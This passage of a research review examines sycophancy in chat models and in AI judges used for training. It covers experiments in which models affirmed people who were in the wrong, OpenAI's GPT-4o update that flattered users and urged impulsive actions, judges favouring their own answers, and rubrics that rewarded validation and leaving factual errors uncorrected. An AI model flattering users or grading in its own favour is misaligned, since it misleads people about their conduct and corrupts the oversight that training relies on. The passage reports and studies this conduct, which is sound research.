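Most claims in the preference collections are at least partly factual. Personal quarrels are a harder test because the person rating the answer has a personal stake in it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such quarrels in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. (This is a different Cheng from the one who argues for prohibitions.) They first gave 11 chat models, some of them now old (such as GPT-4o), 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community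 had ruled that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models still affirmed the poster's actions in 51 per cent of cases on average.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the forum and read a reply that endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. They wrote a message to the other person, then rated how right they felt, how willing they were to make amends and what they thought of the reply. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. The second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour.

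The table gives the estimated effect of the endorsing reply, compared with the disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
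| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants gave higher ratings to the replies that made them surer of themselves and less willing to apologise. In the live chats, the effect on how right participants felt was about twice the effect on their quality ratings, so a modest difference in approval can accompany a larger change in judgment. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsement.

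A warm tone did not significantly affect whether participants thought they were right or wanted to make amends, so a judge that only marked down gushing language would miss most of the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured. Participants also often described models that agreed with them as objective, fair or honest. Asking people to reward honest answers would not help much if they take agreement as a sign of honesty. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply lowered their trust in it but did not significantly reduce its influence on their judgments.

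The experiments compare approval with disapproval and have no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild endorsement. The results therefore don't show how much approval and disapproval each contributed. In the live chats, only one party described the conflict. Some participants may have been right, and their reluctance to apologise could be healthy. The imagined disputes are stronger evidence on this point, since the forum had judged the person in the wrong. Even there, Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately after the reply, and nobody knows whether real relationships would have gone worse.

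### Thumbs-up in real conversations

Sharma, who was first author on the 2023 study of raters, later looked for a similar divergence outside the laboratory. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude using a privacy-preserving tool and rated each for "disempowerment potential". This is the risk that a conversation would leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to hand moral judgments to the model or delegate personal decisions that ought to express their own values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

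For all three kinds of risk, conversations rated moderate or severe received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline, among those for which users had submitted feedback. In a separate test on invented prompts, a preference model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless also sometimes favoured the riskier answer.

Users rate a drafted message before they can regret sending it, so a thumbs-up can leave that regret out. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest, and Claude wrote complete messages with instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. The users appeared to send the messages as written. In other conversations, people who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, some with phrases like "it wasn't me".

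These findings are weaker evidence of harm than the experiments. The ratings describe what a conversation could lead to, and transcripts seldom show what the user did next. People who submit feedback may also differ from those who don't. *Who's in Charge?* acknowledges that the pattern could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and deferring to someone is often sensible. Someone who hates writing difficult messages may be glad to have a script and, on reflection, still endorse having used it. In that case, the thumbs-up was a better guide to the user's welfare than the rating.

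Conversations with users in a delusional or dependent state make up a small part of all feedback, but they can still shape a model's behavior because reinforcement learning adjusts its answers to particular kinds of prompt. If these users reward answers that deepen their delusion or dependence, the model can learn to give such answers in those conversations while behaving well elsewhere.

### The GPT-4o update

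OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update whose training reward included users' reactions. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see the problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

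The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Adding a signal can change which answer wins even when the old signals score both answers as before, just as changing the weights in a rubric can.

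OpenAI called its assessment an early one and did not say how much each change contributed or what the primary signal consisted of. The episode is therefore fair evidence that users' ratings can shift a reward toward flattery, but it doesn't show that an AI judge had been preventing flattery.

OpenAI's checks before release failed in different ways. Its standard behaviour tests looked good, but none of those it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had gone into the reward, so it was a poor way to find a bias in them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

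The testers were people too, so human judgment did not simply fail in this episode. OpenAI describes them as experienced designers who knew its Model Spec well. They judged answers by a written standard, as developers want an AI judge to do, and their judgments came closer to identifying the problem than the users' ratings did. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release and to add tests for sycophancy.

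In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could pick up cases where users come to regret a message they sent, but it would do less for someone who stays pleased with a reply that talked them out of apologising.

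## Tests of judges on fixed answers

An AI judge has no stake in a user's quarrel, so it may rate replies about the quarrel more fairly than the people in those experiments did. But it could still have learned to reward agreement in its own training, or it could favour answers that resemble its own. Researchers test for both faults by examining judges' verdicts on a fixed set of answers. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they don't show what happens when a model is trained on the verdicts, which can amplify the effect of a small fault in the judge.

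### Answers that make the user's decision

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard preference model, trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that ended with an opening for a disempowering answer, such as a claim for the model to confirm or a question about what to do. Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to answer in disempowering ways, wrote ten answers to each. A grader based on Opus counted the disempowering ones, and the researchers kept the 360 conversations that produced the most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each of these, and Opus 4.5 classified them. When a user asked the model to settle a moral question, Opus 4.5 classified an answer as disempowering if it simply settled the question, but not if it declined, asked for consent or pointed the user back to their own values.

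Sharma and colleagues drew N answers to a prompt, kept the one that the preference model scored highest, and checked how often that answer was disempowering as N grew. If half the answers to a prompt were disempowering, a preference model that ignored disempowerment would pick a disempowering answer half the time, whatever N was. A model that avoided such answers whenever possible would pick one only when all N were disempowering, which happens 0.4 per cent of the time at N = 8. They compared the real preference model with one that always avoided disempowering answers when it could and one that always chose them when it could. The real model's rate of picking disempowering answers changed little as N grew.

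Sharma and colleagues conclude that such a preference model "does not robustly disincentivize disempowerment". It sometimes preferred a disempowering answer even when the sample contained an alternative, but it did not strongly favor disempowering answers, which is better than users' thumbs-up ratings would suggest. They suspect that preference data mostly record satisfaction at the time, and they want preference models to be trained on an explicit signal about empowerment.

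Some of this indifference may be reasonable. A user who asks a direct question may be well served by a direct answer, and under Anthropic's constitution Claude should respect people's ability to decide what is good for them. The grader was also noisy. It sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference, or to answers with identical advice because one added a phrase like "but you know best". Sharma and colleagues think the true effect may therefore be smaller than the measured one. Random grading errors could also hide an effect by making a real trend look weaker. The grader was an AI judge applying a written definition of disempowerment, so its errors give some reason for caution about using such a judge to supply the missing signal.

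### How much praise is deserved

Praise is easier to define than disempowerment, but a judge still has to decide how much of it a person has earned. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Praise* that the same words can be kind to a child who has solved 5 + 5 and absurd to a mathematics professor. Their metric, SyPr, separates identifying praise from judging how much is earned.

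A language model first goes through the answer sentence by sentence, looking for praise of the person ("You're brilliant"), of the process ("You thought through this carefully") or of the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). It gives each instance an intensity mᵢ between 0 and 1. For each target t, the observed praise is the sum

Pₜ(r) = Σ mᵢ, over all instances in answer r that praise target t.

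The metric then estimates the warranted praise Wₜ(p, u) from the kind of person the user is, p, and the quality of what they wrote, u. Praise counts as excessive to the extent that Pₜ exceeds Wₜ, and SyPr combines the excess across the three targets. Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that no formula can determine how much praise is right in every culture, and they leave the standards adjustable.

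The comparison of SyPr with human labels uses AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a metric gives a higher score to a randomly chosen excessive answer than to a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counting as half. For example, if a judge scores three excessive answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two acceptable ones 0.5 and 0.2, it orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

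SyPr scored 0.919, compared with 0.700 for a GPT-5.4 judge asked directly and 0.763 for an earlier metric for social sycophancy, which looks for signs such as emotional validation and acceptance of the user's framing. The GPT-5.4 judge therefore put about three pairs in ten in the wrong order, which makes it a poor basis for a reward. The comparison somewhat favours SyPr, though, because SyPr is given a description of the user and an annotated estimate of the quality of their contribution, while a judge in training usually has to infer both from the conversation. SyPr also depends on a language model to find and rate the praise. Language models seem able to recognise praise when asked about one sentence at a time, and the hard part is probably deciding how much the user deserves.

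That decision matters most where there is no answer key. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9 per cent of its answers on moral reasoning, compared with 1.3 per cent on economics and 0.3 per cent on chemistry. GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9 per cent of its moral reasoning answers. A model that overpraises in its own answers may also be less likely to penalise overpraise as a judge, but these figures don't measure that.

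### When the user's own work is under review

A user who asks for feedback on an essay or a proof usually shows which verdict they hope for. *Check My Work?* (2025) simulated students who mentioned a possible answer when they asked a question. All five models tested were more likely to answer correctly when the student mentioned the right answer, and much less likely to when the student mentioned a wrong one. Most of the effect came from models changing their answer to match the student's.

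*The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* tests models on grading mathematical solutions. It also gives them problems that contradict themselves, to see whether they produce a solution anyway. GPT-5.2 behaved sycophantically on 36.03 per cent of these, or 70.24 per cent when the researchers excluded problems beyond its competence. These figures come from solving problems, so they don't directly measure how accurately the model grades. Further preference training made the failures more common, whereas in three small open models most of the flattery arose before preference training. Steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity along a suitable direction, reduced the failures.

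It is unclear how far such results apply to judges, because a judge reads the user's opinion in a transcript and isn't asked to agree with it. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of how stable judges' verdicts are, reports that most research on sycophancy has examined models as assistants. It cites an experiment in which a single "Are you sure?" lowered models' accuracy by 5 to 25 per cent, but a judge scoring answers for training normally faces no such challenge. Some direct evidence of bias in judging comes from Google's Gemma, which put a positive weight on sycophancy when it ranked answers under Claude's constitution. If the user's opinion sways a judge as it sways an assistant, the judge will accept the user's claim before it considers whether the answer should have challenged it. A developer could test this by asking the judge to assess the claim with and without seeing the user's opinion.

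### Why a high win rate can mislead

A judge could also favour answers because they come from its own model or model family. The obvious test is to let a judge choose between its own answers and another model's, and count how often it picks its own. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, explain what goes wrong with that. They write the probability that a judge prefers its own answer as

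P = σ(δ + b),

where δ is the real difference in quality, b is the judge's bias toward itself, and σ turns the sum into a probability. An unbiased judge whose answers are much better, with δ = 2 and b = 0, picks its own 88 per cent of the time. A biased judge whose answers are only as good as its rival's, with δ = 0 and b = 0.5, does so 62 per cent of the time. By win rate, the fair judge looks worse.

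Chen and colleagues therefore take the judge's win rate for its own answers and subtract the win rate that a panel of three other models gives them. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers 52.3 per cent of the time, while the panel picked them 54.5 per cent of the time, which suggests a slight bias against its own answers. The panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons, so its picks are a usable stand-in for quality, but small differences could come from its errors.

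Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used newer models and a measure that needs no reference verdict. Eight models each answered 620 medical questions that practising US physicians had submitted through OpenEvidence, a platform for clinical questions. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question. For each answer, the rank bias is

average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the judge that wrote it.

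Lower ranks are better, so a positive value means that a judge placed its own answer closer to first than the other judges did. The table also gives a score bias, which makes the same comparison using scores from 0 to 5 on each of five criteria.

| Model | Average rank from all judges | How often it ranked its own answer above a rival's | Rank bias (places) | Score bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
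| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 73.7% | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 59.8% | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 56.8% | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | +0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The two Qwen judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, but their win rates would not show this because the answers were weak and lost. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did but ranked them more than two places higher. It is a strict marker and must have scored everyone else's answers lower still.

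The rank measure can understate a judge's bias toward its own answers when other judges already rank them near the top. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, and Opus almost always ranked them first. Its bias of 0.97 is therefore nearly the largest the measure could have recorded, and the true bias could be greater.

A gap in ranks also doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol overrated its answers or the other seven judges underrated them. Ansari and colleagues could not settle this because the physicians' review of the answers was still incomplete. Studies that compare judges with clinicians address the question more directly. In Ansari and colleagues' second experiment, the models played physicians in 200 consultations with a simulated patient. The average bias was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on how much of the consultation the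 judges saw.

### Poor judging that looks like bias

Judges may also pick their own bad answers because a model that gets a question wrong often fails to recognise the right answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated this weakness from bias with a control. For questions where the judge had given the worse of two answers, they measured the probability that it chose its own answer. They then replaced that answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured again. The difference between the two probabilities is the judge's bias towards its own answers.

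On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 65.4 per cent. Subtracting its votes for other models' wrong answers left 23.3 points. Across 37,448 comparisons, poor judging accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Some bias remained, especially on language understanding, following instructions and translation, but about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

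This control overturns Chen and colleagues' finding that larger judges were less biased. In their measurements, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, overstated its win rate by 41.7 percentage points, and the 14-billion-parameter version overstated its own by 2.1. Roytburg and colleagues reused the answers Chen's team had published. The table shows how likely each size of Qwen2.5 was to vote for its own inferior answer to open-ended requests, and how much of that remained after the control.

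| Size of judge (billions of parameters) | Votes for its own inferior answer | Left after the control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| 14 | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest judges performed close to chance, whoever had written the answer. The larger ones made fewer mistakes, but more of those mistakes favoured their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026; not the Yang who traced flattery through the stages of training) reach a similar conclusion with a different method in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They kept only judges that picked the clearly better answer at least 80 per cent of the time, then compared them on pairs of roughly equal quality. Among 20 models, more capable judges were often no less biased than weaker ones, and sometimes more biased.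 The matching was only approximate, though. Two reference models scored every answer on a ten-point scale, and the researchers called a pair equal if the average scores were within 0.25 points, but the two models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average.

Roytburg and colleagues tested older judges, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and for open-ended tasks they relied on other models to decide which answer was worse. Their explanation also can't account for all of Ansari's results. A judge that ranked at random would put its own answer between fourth and fifth place on average, so confusion alone could look like self-preference in the Qwen models, whose answers the other judges put near the bottom. But GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers between first and second on average while the other judges put them between fourth and fifth, and random error doesn't produce that difference.

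### Style and authorship labels

The source of the remaining bias is still disputed. A judge might respond to a familiar style, to standards it shares with the writer, or to a belief that it wrote the answer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style. Ten models were each given the same list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of characters, events, settings and styles, and chose the 20 they thought would make the best story. No story was written, and the models scored each set of 20 for originality, coherence and two other qualities on a scale from 1 to 7. Because every item came from the same list, the wording did not reveal who had chosen it, but each model had recognisable tastes. A simple classifier identified which model had chosen a set half the time, compared with 10 per cent by guessing.

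Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, scored its own sets 1.09 points higher, but nearly all the other judges also rated its sets highly. After Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that put at least 81 per cent of their ratings on two adjacent scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

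They then told the judges who had chosen each set, sometimes falsely. A set labelled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than one labelled as the work of another language model, and who had really chosen it made almost no difference. Six judges raised scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered scores for sets labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. In a smaller repeat with research proposals, the label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

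When Ansari and colleagues showed judges the names of the models, self-preference instead fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Their labels were true and named specific models, and a judge may connect a model's name with itself less readily than it does the words "your own". Both studies indicate that hiding names won't remove a preference that comes from the text. Training pipelines seldom tell a judge who wrote an answer, so Chae's label effect matters mostly where a model openly reviews its own work, as in the first stage of Constitutional AI.

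Chen and colleagues give the best evidence that style causes some of the preference. They had another model rewrite the competing answers in the same style, either humorous or attractive, with little change in meaning. In the attractive style, the bias of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3 to 1.4. A judge's own style could also include features that make an answer good, so answers in that style may score well for legitimate reasons.

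### Self-preference under rubrics

A judge using a rubric gives many narrow verdicts, which ought to leave less room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this first with criteria that a computer program can check, such as whether an answer avoids commas or whether code passes a test. They measured how often the judge passed answers on criteria they had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

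On code, GPT-5's ratio was about 20 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.78. GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97 per cent of the tests, so its ratio compares two small error rates and overstates the practical effect. On instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were statistically clear. The bias persisted under objective criteria, though judges favoured themselves much more when they compared two answers directly.

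Pombal and colleagues then used HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with human-written criteria, some of them about tone. Since no program can check tone, they treated the majority verdict of five models from different companies as correct. Six of the twelve judges were clearly more lenient toward their own answers, and four were clearly harsher. GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than its general leniency would explain, and the smallest Gemma model gave itself 10.9 points more. The five reference models were also among the judges, so the true bias is probably somewhat larger.

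Judges also overrated their own answers more on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy, and least on criteria about following instructions. The bias was stronger on negative criteria, which deduct points when met. A ban on flattery is a negative criterion about communication, so a judge may be especially lenient when its own family's answers break one. Pombal and colleagues didn't test flattery, so this is only an inference from their results on medical conversations.

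### Remedies

Most of the methods researchers have tried for reducing self-preference help somewhat. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of five judges from different families was at least as accurate as each member and less biased, though some bias remained. The gain came mainly from including good judges and less from mixing families. Dropping the criteria on which judges disagreed also reduced the bias, but it could remove criteria that matter for welfare, because judges are likely to disagree most about difficult cases, such as how firmly to question a distressed user. The public constitution similarly left out divisive statements.

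Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on one quality at a time instead of choosing an overall winner, which cut self-preference by 31.5 per cent on average. Ansari and colleagues found no benefit from criteria, as the bias was 1.26 places without the five criteria and 1.22 with them. Their judges scored answers on each criterion but did not have to follow those scores when ranking the answers overall. Criteria may help only when the final verdict has to depend on them, as it does in a rubric with fixed weights.

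Once Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, asking judges to reason before choosing gave inconsistent results and made the Qwen judges more biased. Pombal and colleagues found no benefit from more reasoning effort. Chen and colleagues reduced the bias of two different models by training both on the same data, but a developer that did this with a judge and its policy would only make the two more alike.

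### A familiar way of showing care

How a judge's self-preference would affect people's welfare depends on how it enters training. If every candidate answer comes from the same policy, a bonus for authorship alone changes nothing. In the idealised formula from Shapira and colleagues, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is its reward, and divides by a normalising constant Z. Adding the same amount c to every reward multiplies both exp(βr) and Z by exp(βc), so the two factors cancel. The bonus does matter when a developer collects judgments on answers from several models and trains a preference model on them, which would then learn to reward whatever distinguishes the favoured family's answers.

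Within a single policy, the bias matters if some of its answers resemble the judge's own more than others do. Suppose the user with the forgotten anniversary could get a short reply that asks what the partner said before walking out, or a longer one in the style of the judge's model family that names the user's feelings, calls them valid and ends with three gentle questions. In this invented example, the judge rates the short reply 7 for welfare and the long one 6, then adds a bonus of 2 times each reply's resemblance to its own style, which is 0.2 for the short reply and 0.9 for the long one. The long reply then scores 7.8 and the short one 7.4. If something like this happens, training would push the policy toward one way of showing care even where the judge rated a different reply as better for the user.

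The evidence for this is indirect. Ansari and colleagues measured self-preference on medical answers, where the judges didn't know who had written what. On average, judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. The gap was about as large for a judge's own answer alone, but the family average includes that answer. Chen and colleagues showed that part of the preference follows style, and Pombal and colleagues showed that it is stronger on criteria about communication. None of these studies tested emotional support or checked whether the favoured style was worse for anyone. If a family's style is good for people, rewarding it would do no harm and might help. Rewriting all answers in one neutral style before judging would reduce the bias, but the wording of a supportive reply is part of the help, and the judge would be grading something the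 user never reads.

A judge from another company would avoid the simplest form of the problem. But *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of family preference in panels of judges, cites evidence that judges favour models that function similarly to them, even outside their own family. Pombal and colleagues add that most models are probably related to some degree, through similar training data or learning from each other's outputs. If models from several companies have picked up the same reassuring phrases, a panel of those models might reward the phrases unanimously.

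## Training models on principles about flattery and support

If judges from several companies all reward the same reassuring phrases, a developer can give them a written principle against flattery. Whether that helps depends on how the trained model behaves. Since 2023, a few research groups have trained models on AI verdicts using different principles. Some principles reduced flattery, but others that seemed to ask only for kindness increased it.

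### A judge that ranked against its constitution

Gaebler and colleagues trained three open models, Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, on rewards built from Claude's constitution. Each model acted as its own judge, scoring candidate answers on 89 rubric items and ranking them according to the constitution. The fitted weights show which behaviours each model favoured when told to follow the constitution.

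For flattery, Gaebler and colleagues adapted a test from Sharma and colleagues. A user shares a poem or a mathematical solution, says they really like or dislike it, and asks for feedback, which must end with a rating from 1 to 5. Because repeated sampling tends to produce much the same answer, Gaebler and colleagues had the model write five pieces of feedback on each text, each making an honest case for a different rating. The model then ranked the five by picking the one that best fitted the constitution, then the best of the remaining four, and so on.

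The fitting assumes that the judge picks answer y with probability

P(y) = exp(R(y)) / Σ exp(R(y′)), over all answers y′ not yet ranked,

where R is the weighted sum of an answer's scores. It then finds the weights that make the observed rankings most probable. Suppose two answers have the same scores on everything except sycophancy, where one scores 2 and the other 0. With an invented weight of +0.3 on that item, the judge would pick the sycophantic answer 65 per cent of the time. With a weight of −0.3, it would do so 35 per cent of the time.

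Gemma's fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. Qwen's was close to zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. All three used the same constitution, so the difference came from the judges. A preference model trained on Gemma's rankings could have learned the same tendency without anyone noticing, because it produces only a single score.

A positive weight on sycophancy doesn't prove that Gemma ranked answers higher because they were flattering. Each fit estimated 89 weights from about 800 rankings, and only 200 of those rankings concerned feedback on texts. The items also overlap, so the weight may partly reflect some other quality of the same answers. But a model trained on the fitted reward would still score higher for sycophancy, whatever the reason for the weight.

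### Penalising the shift toward the user

The language model that drafted the rubric had defined sycophancy by features such as praising language. Gaebler and colleagues replaced this definition because praise may be deserved, and a model trained to avoid it might become cold without becoming more independent. Their grader compares the substance of an answer with that of a fresh reply written without the user's opinion. It records whether the answer has moved toward or away from what the user wants to hear, and rates the size of the shift from 0 (no meaningful change) to 4 (a wholesale change). A changed rating counts as 2 and a changed overall verdict as 3. The grader must ignore tone, warmth and length.

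A shift toward the user's wishes raises the sycophancy score, and a shift away from them raises the score on a separate item called "performative independence". The modified reward penalises both:

R′ = R − β · σ · (sycophancy + performative independence).

σ is the standard deviation of the original reward across the candidate answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. As an invented example, let σ be 1, and let 3 be the rating a model would give a poem if it did not know the user's opinion. The user says they love the poem. Feedback awarding a 5 has an original reward of 2.0 and a shift of 3, while feedback awarding a 3 has a reward of 1.2 and no shift. Without a penalty, the flattering feedback gets the higher reward. With β = 0.5, it loses 1.5 points and falls to 0.5, below the other feedback's 1.2. Feedback awarding a 1 to prove the model's independence would also lose 1.5 points.

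The fresh reply therefore serves as the standard, and it may be wrong. A model that gives nearly every poem a 4 would incur no penalty, because its rating doesn't change with the user's opinion. The penalty teaches a model to tell a poem's admirers and critics the same thing, which is only one part of honest feedback.

For each of 1,000 texts, Gaebler and colleagues took the candidate with the highest modified reward and trained the model to imitate it. They mixed in 250 ordinary examples to preserve the model's general abilities, and trained a separate copy for each strength of penalty. They then compared each copy's average rating when users said they liked a text with its average when users said they disliked the same text. As the penalty increased, the gap between the two averages shrank substantially in all three models. The improvement carried over to feedback on arguments, which they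 had kept out of training. With the stronger penalties, the gap was smaller than in any of the existing models they tested for comparison.

Some gap remained even when the penalty took priority over everything else. Gaebler and colleagues attribute this partly to grading errors. If the grader mistakenly rates the more sycophantic answer as the less sycophantic one, a heavy penalty can favour it. Averaging several gradings of each answer should help.

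They also tried a correction that does not require anyone to spot a suspicious weight. They refitted the rewards so that desirable behaviours could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights, and got similar results. Under this constraint, Gemma's weight on sycophancy could be no more negative than its rankings justified, and might well be zero. That would stop the reward from favouring flattery, but a developer who wanted to discourage it would still have to add a penalty.

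The training method may make these results look safer than they are. The policy imitated answers from a fixed pool instead of searching for new ones that would score well, so it had little opportunity to exploit the grader's mistakes, which models trained by reinforcement learning often do. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also trained only one copy for each setting, so their confidence intervals don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. Rating a poem is also much easier to get right than giving advice about a marriage.

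### Rewarding care

The same rubric contains items about support, and Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on four of them together. These items reward an answer for attending to the person's circumstances, respecting their intelligence, engaging as a very knowledgeable friend would, and serving the aims behind the request. The researchers used harmful requests for which annotators had judged the more helpful answer to be less safe. Raising the weight made all three trained models more helpful, in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked, and also more harmful. The same happened with kinds of request they had left out of training, including ones involving psychological harm and manipulation.

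They chose requests on which helpfulness and safety conflict and left the weights on the harm items unchanged, so one would expect some increase in harm. Still, these four items sound like they describe a good friend, who would sometimes refuse. Refusal has to come from other items, whose influence shrinks as the weight on care grows.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested what happens when a rubric has no other items. They started with 3,602 labels from a catalogue of values that researchers had observed in 308,210 real conversations between people and AI. Claude Sonnet 4 rated how likely a judge would be to make a model more sycophantic if it gave too much weight to each value, and 2,072 labels scored at least 3 out of 5. The team then took 200 of these that were both risky and fairly common, and asked the model to predict which of two replies a judge who strongly prioritised each value would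 choose in 20 scenarios. In each scenario, one reply was sycophantic and the other was more appropriate.

The predictions suggest that writing "welfare" into the principles may not stop a judge from rewarding sycophancy. The model predicted that a judge who prioritised psychological well-being would choose the sycophantic reply in 18 of the 20 scenarios, and it predicted the same number for empathy, emotional safety and mentorship. For safety it was 11 of 20, about chance. These are one model's guesses about an imaginary judge, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not check them against human raters, so they used them only to choose which values to test in training.

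They selected 20 distinct values that seemed likely to favour agreement. Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each, from instructions that did not mention sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that validate the user's views and "avoid expressing doubt or uncertainty that might undermine their confidence". Each value also had an opposing rubric, which for supportiveness rewarded appropriate doubt and warranted challenges to the user's position.

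The policy was Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. For each prompt it wrote eight answers, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each from 1 to 5 under the rubric. The training algorithm, called GRPO, rescales the scores within each group of eight:

advantage = (r − μ) / (s + ε),

where r is an answer's reward, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. If seven answers score 3 and one scores 4, the better one has an advantage of roughly 2.5 and the others about −0.4. If seven score 1 and one scores 5, the advantages are almost exactly the same. A judge that only slightly prefers validation can therefore push the policy as hard as one that strongly prefers it, provided that its preference is consistent.

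After 1,000 training steps, the policies showed inappropriate agreement on 39.88 per cent of test messages on average under the emphasised rubrics and 36.93 per cent under the opposing ones, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The emphasised rubric produced more inappropriate agreement for each of the 20 values. The table shows the five largest differences.

| Value | What the judge rewarded or penalised under the emphasised rubric | Difference (points) |
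|---|---|---|
| Supportiveness | Rewarded validating the user's views, penalised challenges | 5.98 |
| Narrative integrity | Rewarded accepting the user's account, penalised alternative interpretations | 4.66 |
| Social harmony | Rewarded avoiding corrections, even of factual errors | 3.97 |
| Responsiveness | Penalised caveats and redirection | 3.73 |
| User compliance | Rewarded agreement, penalised any pushback | 3.73 |

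When asked to turn a pleasant-sounding value into a rubric, Claude Opus included an instruction to reward answers that leave factual errors alone. Few developers would knowingly give a judge that instruction, but one who delegates the drafting and reads the result quickly could end up with something similar. The narrative integrity rubric seems especially bad for the user with the forgotten anniversary, who has given one side of the story and would benefit from another interpretation.

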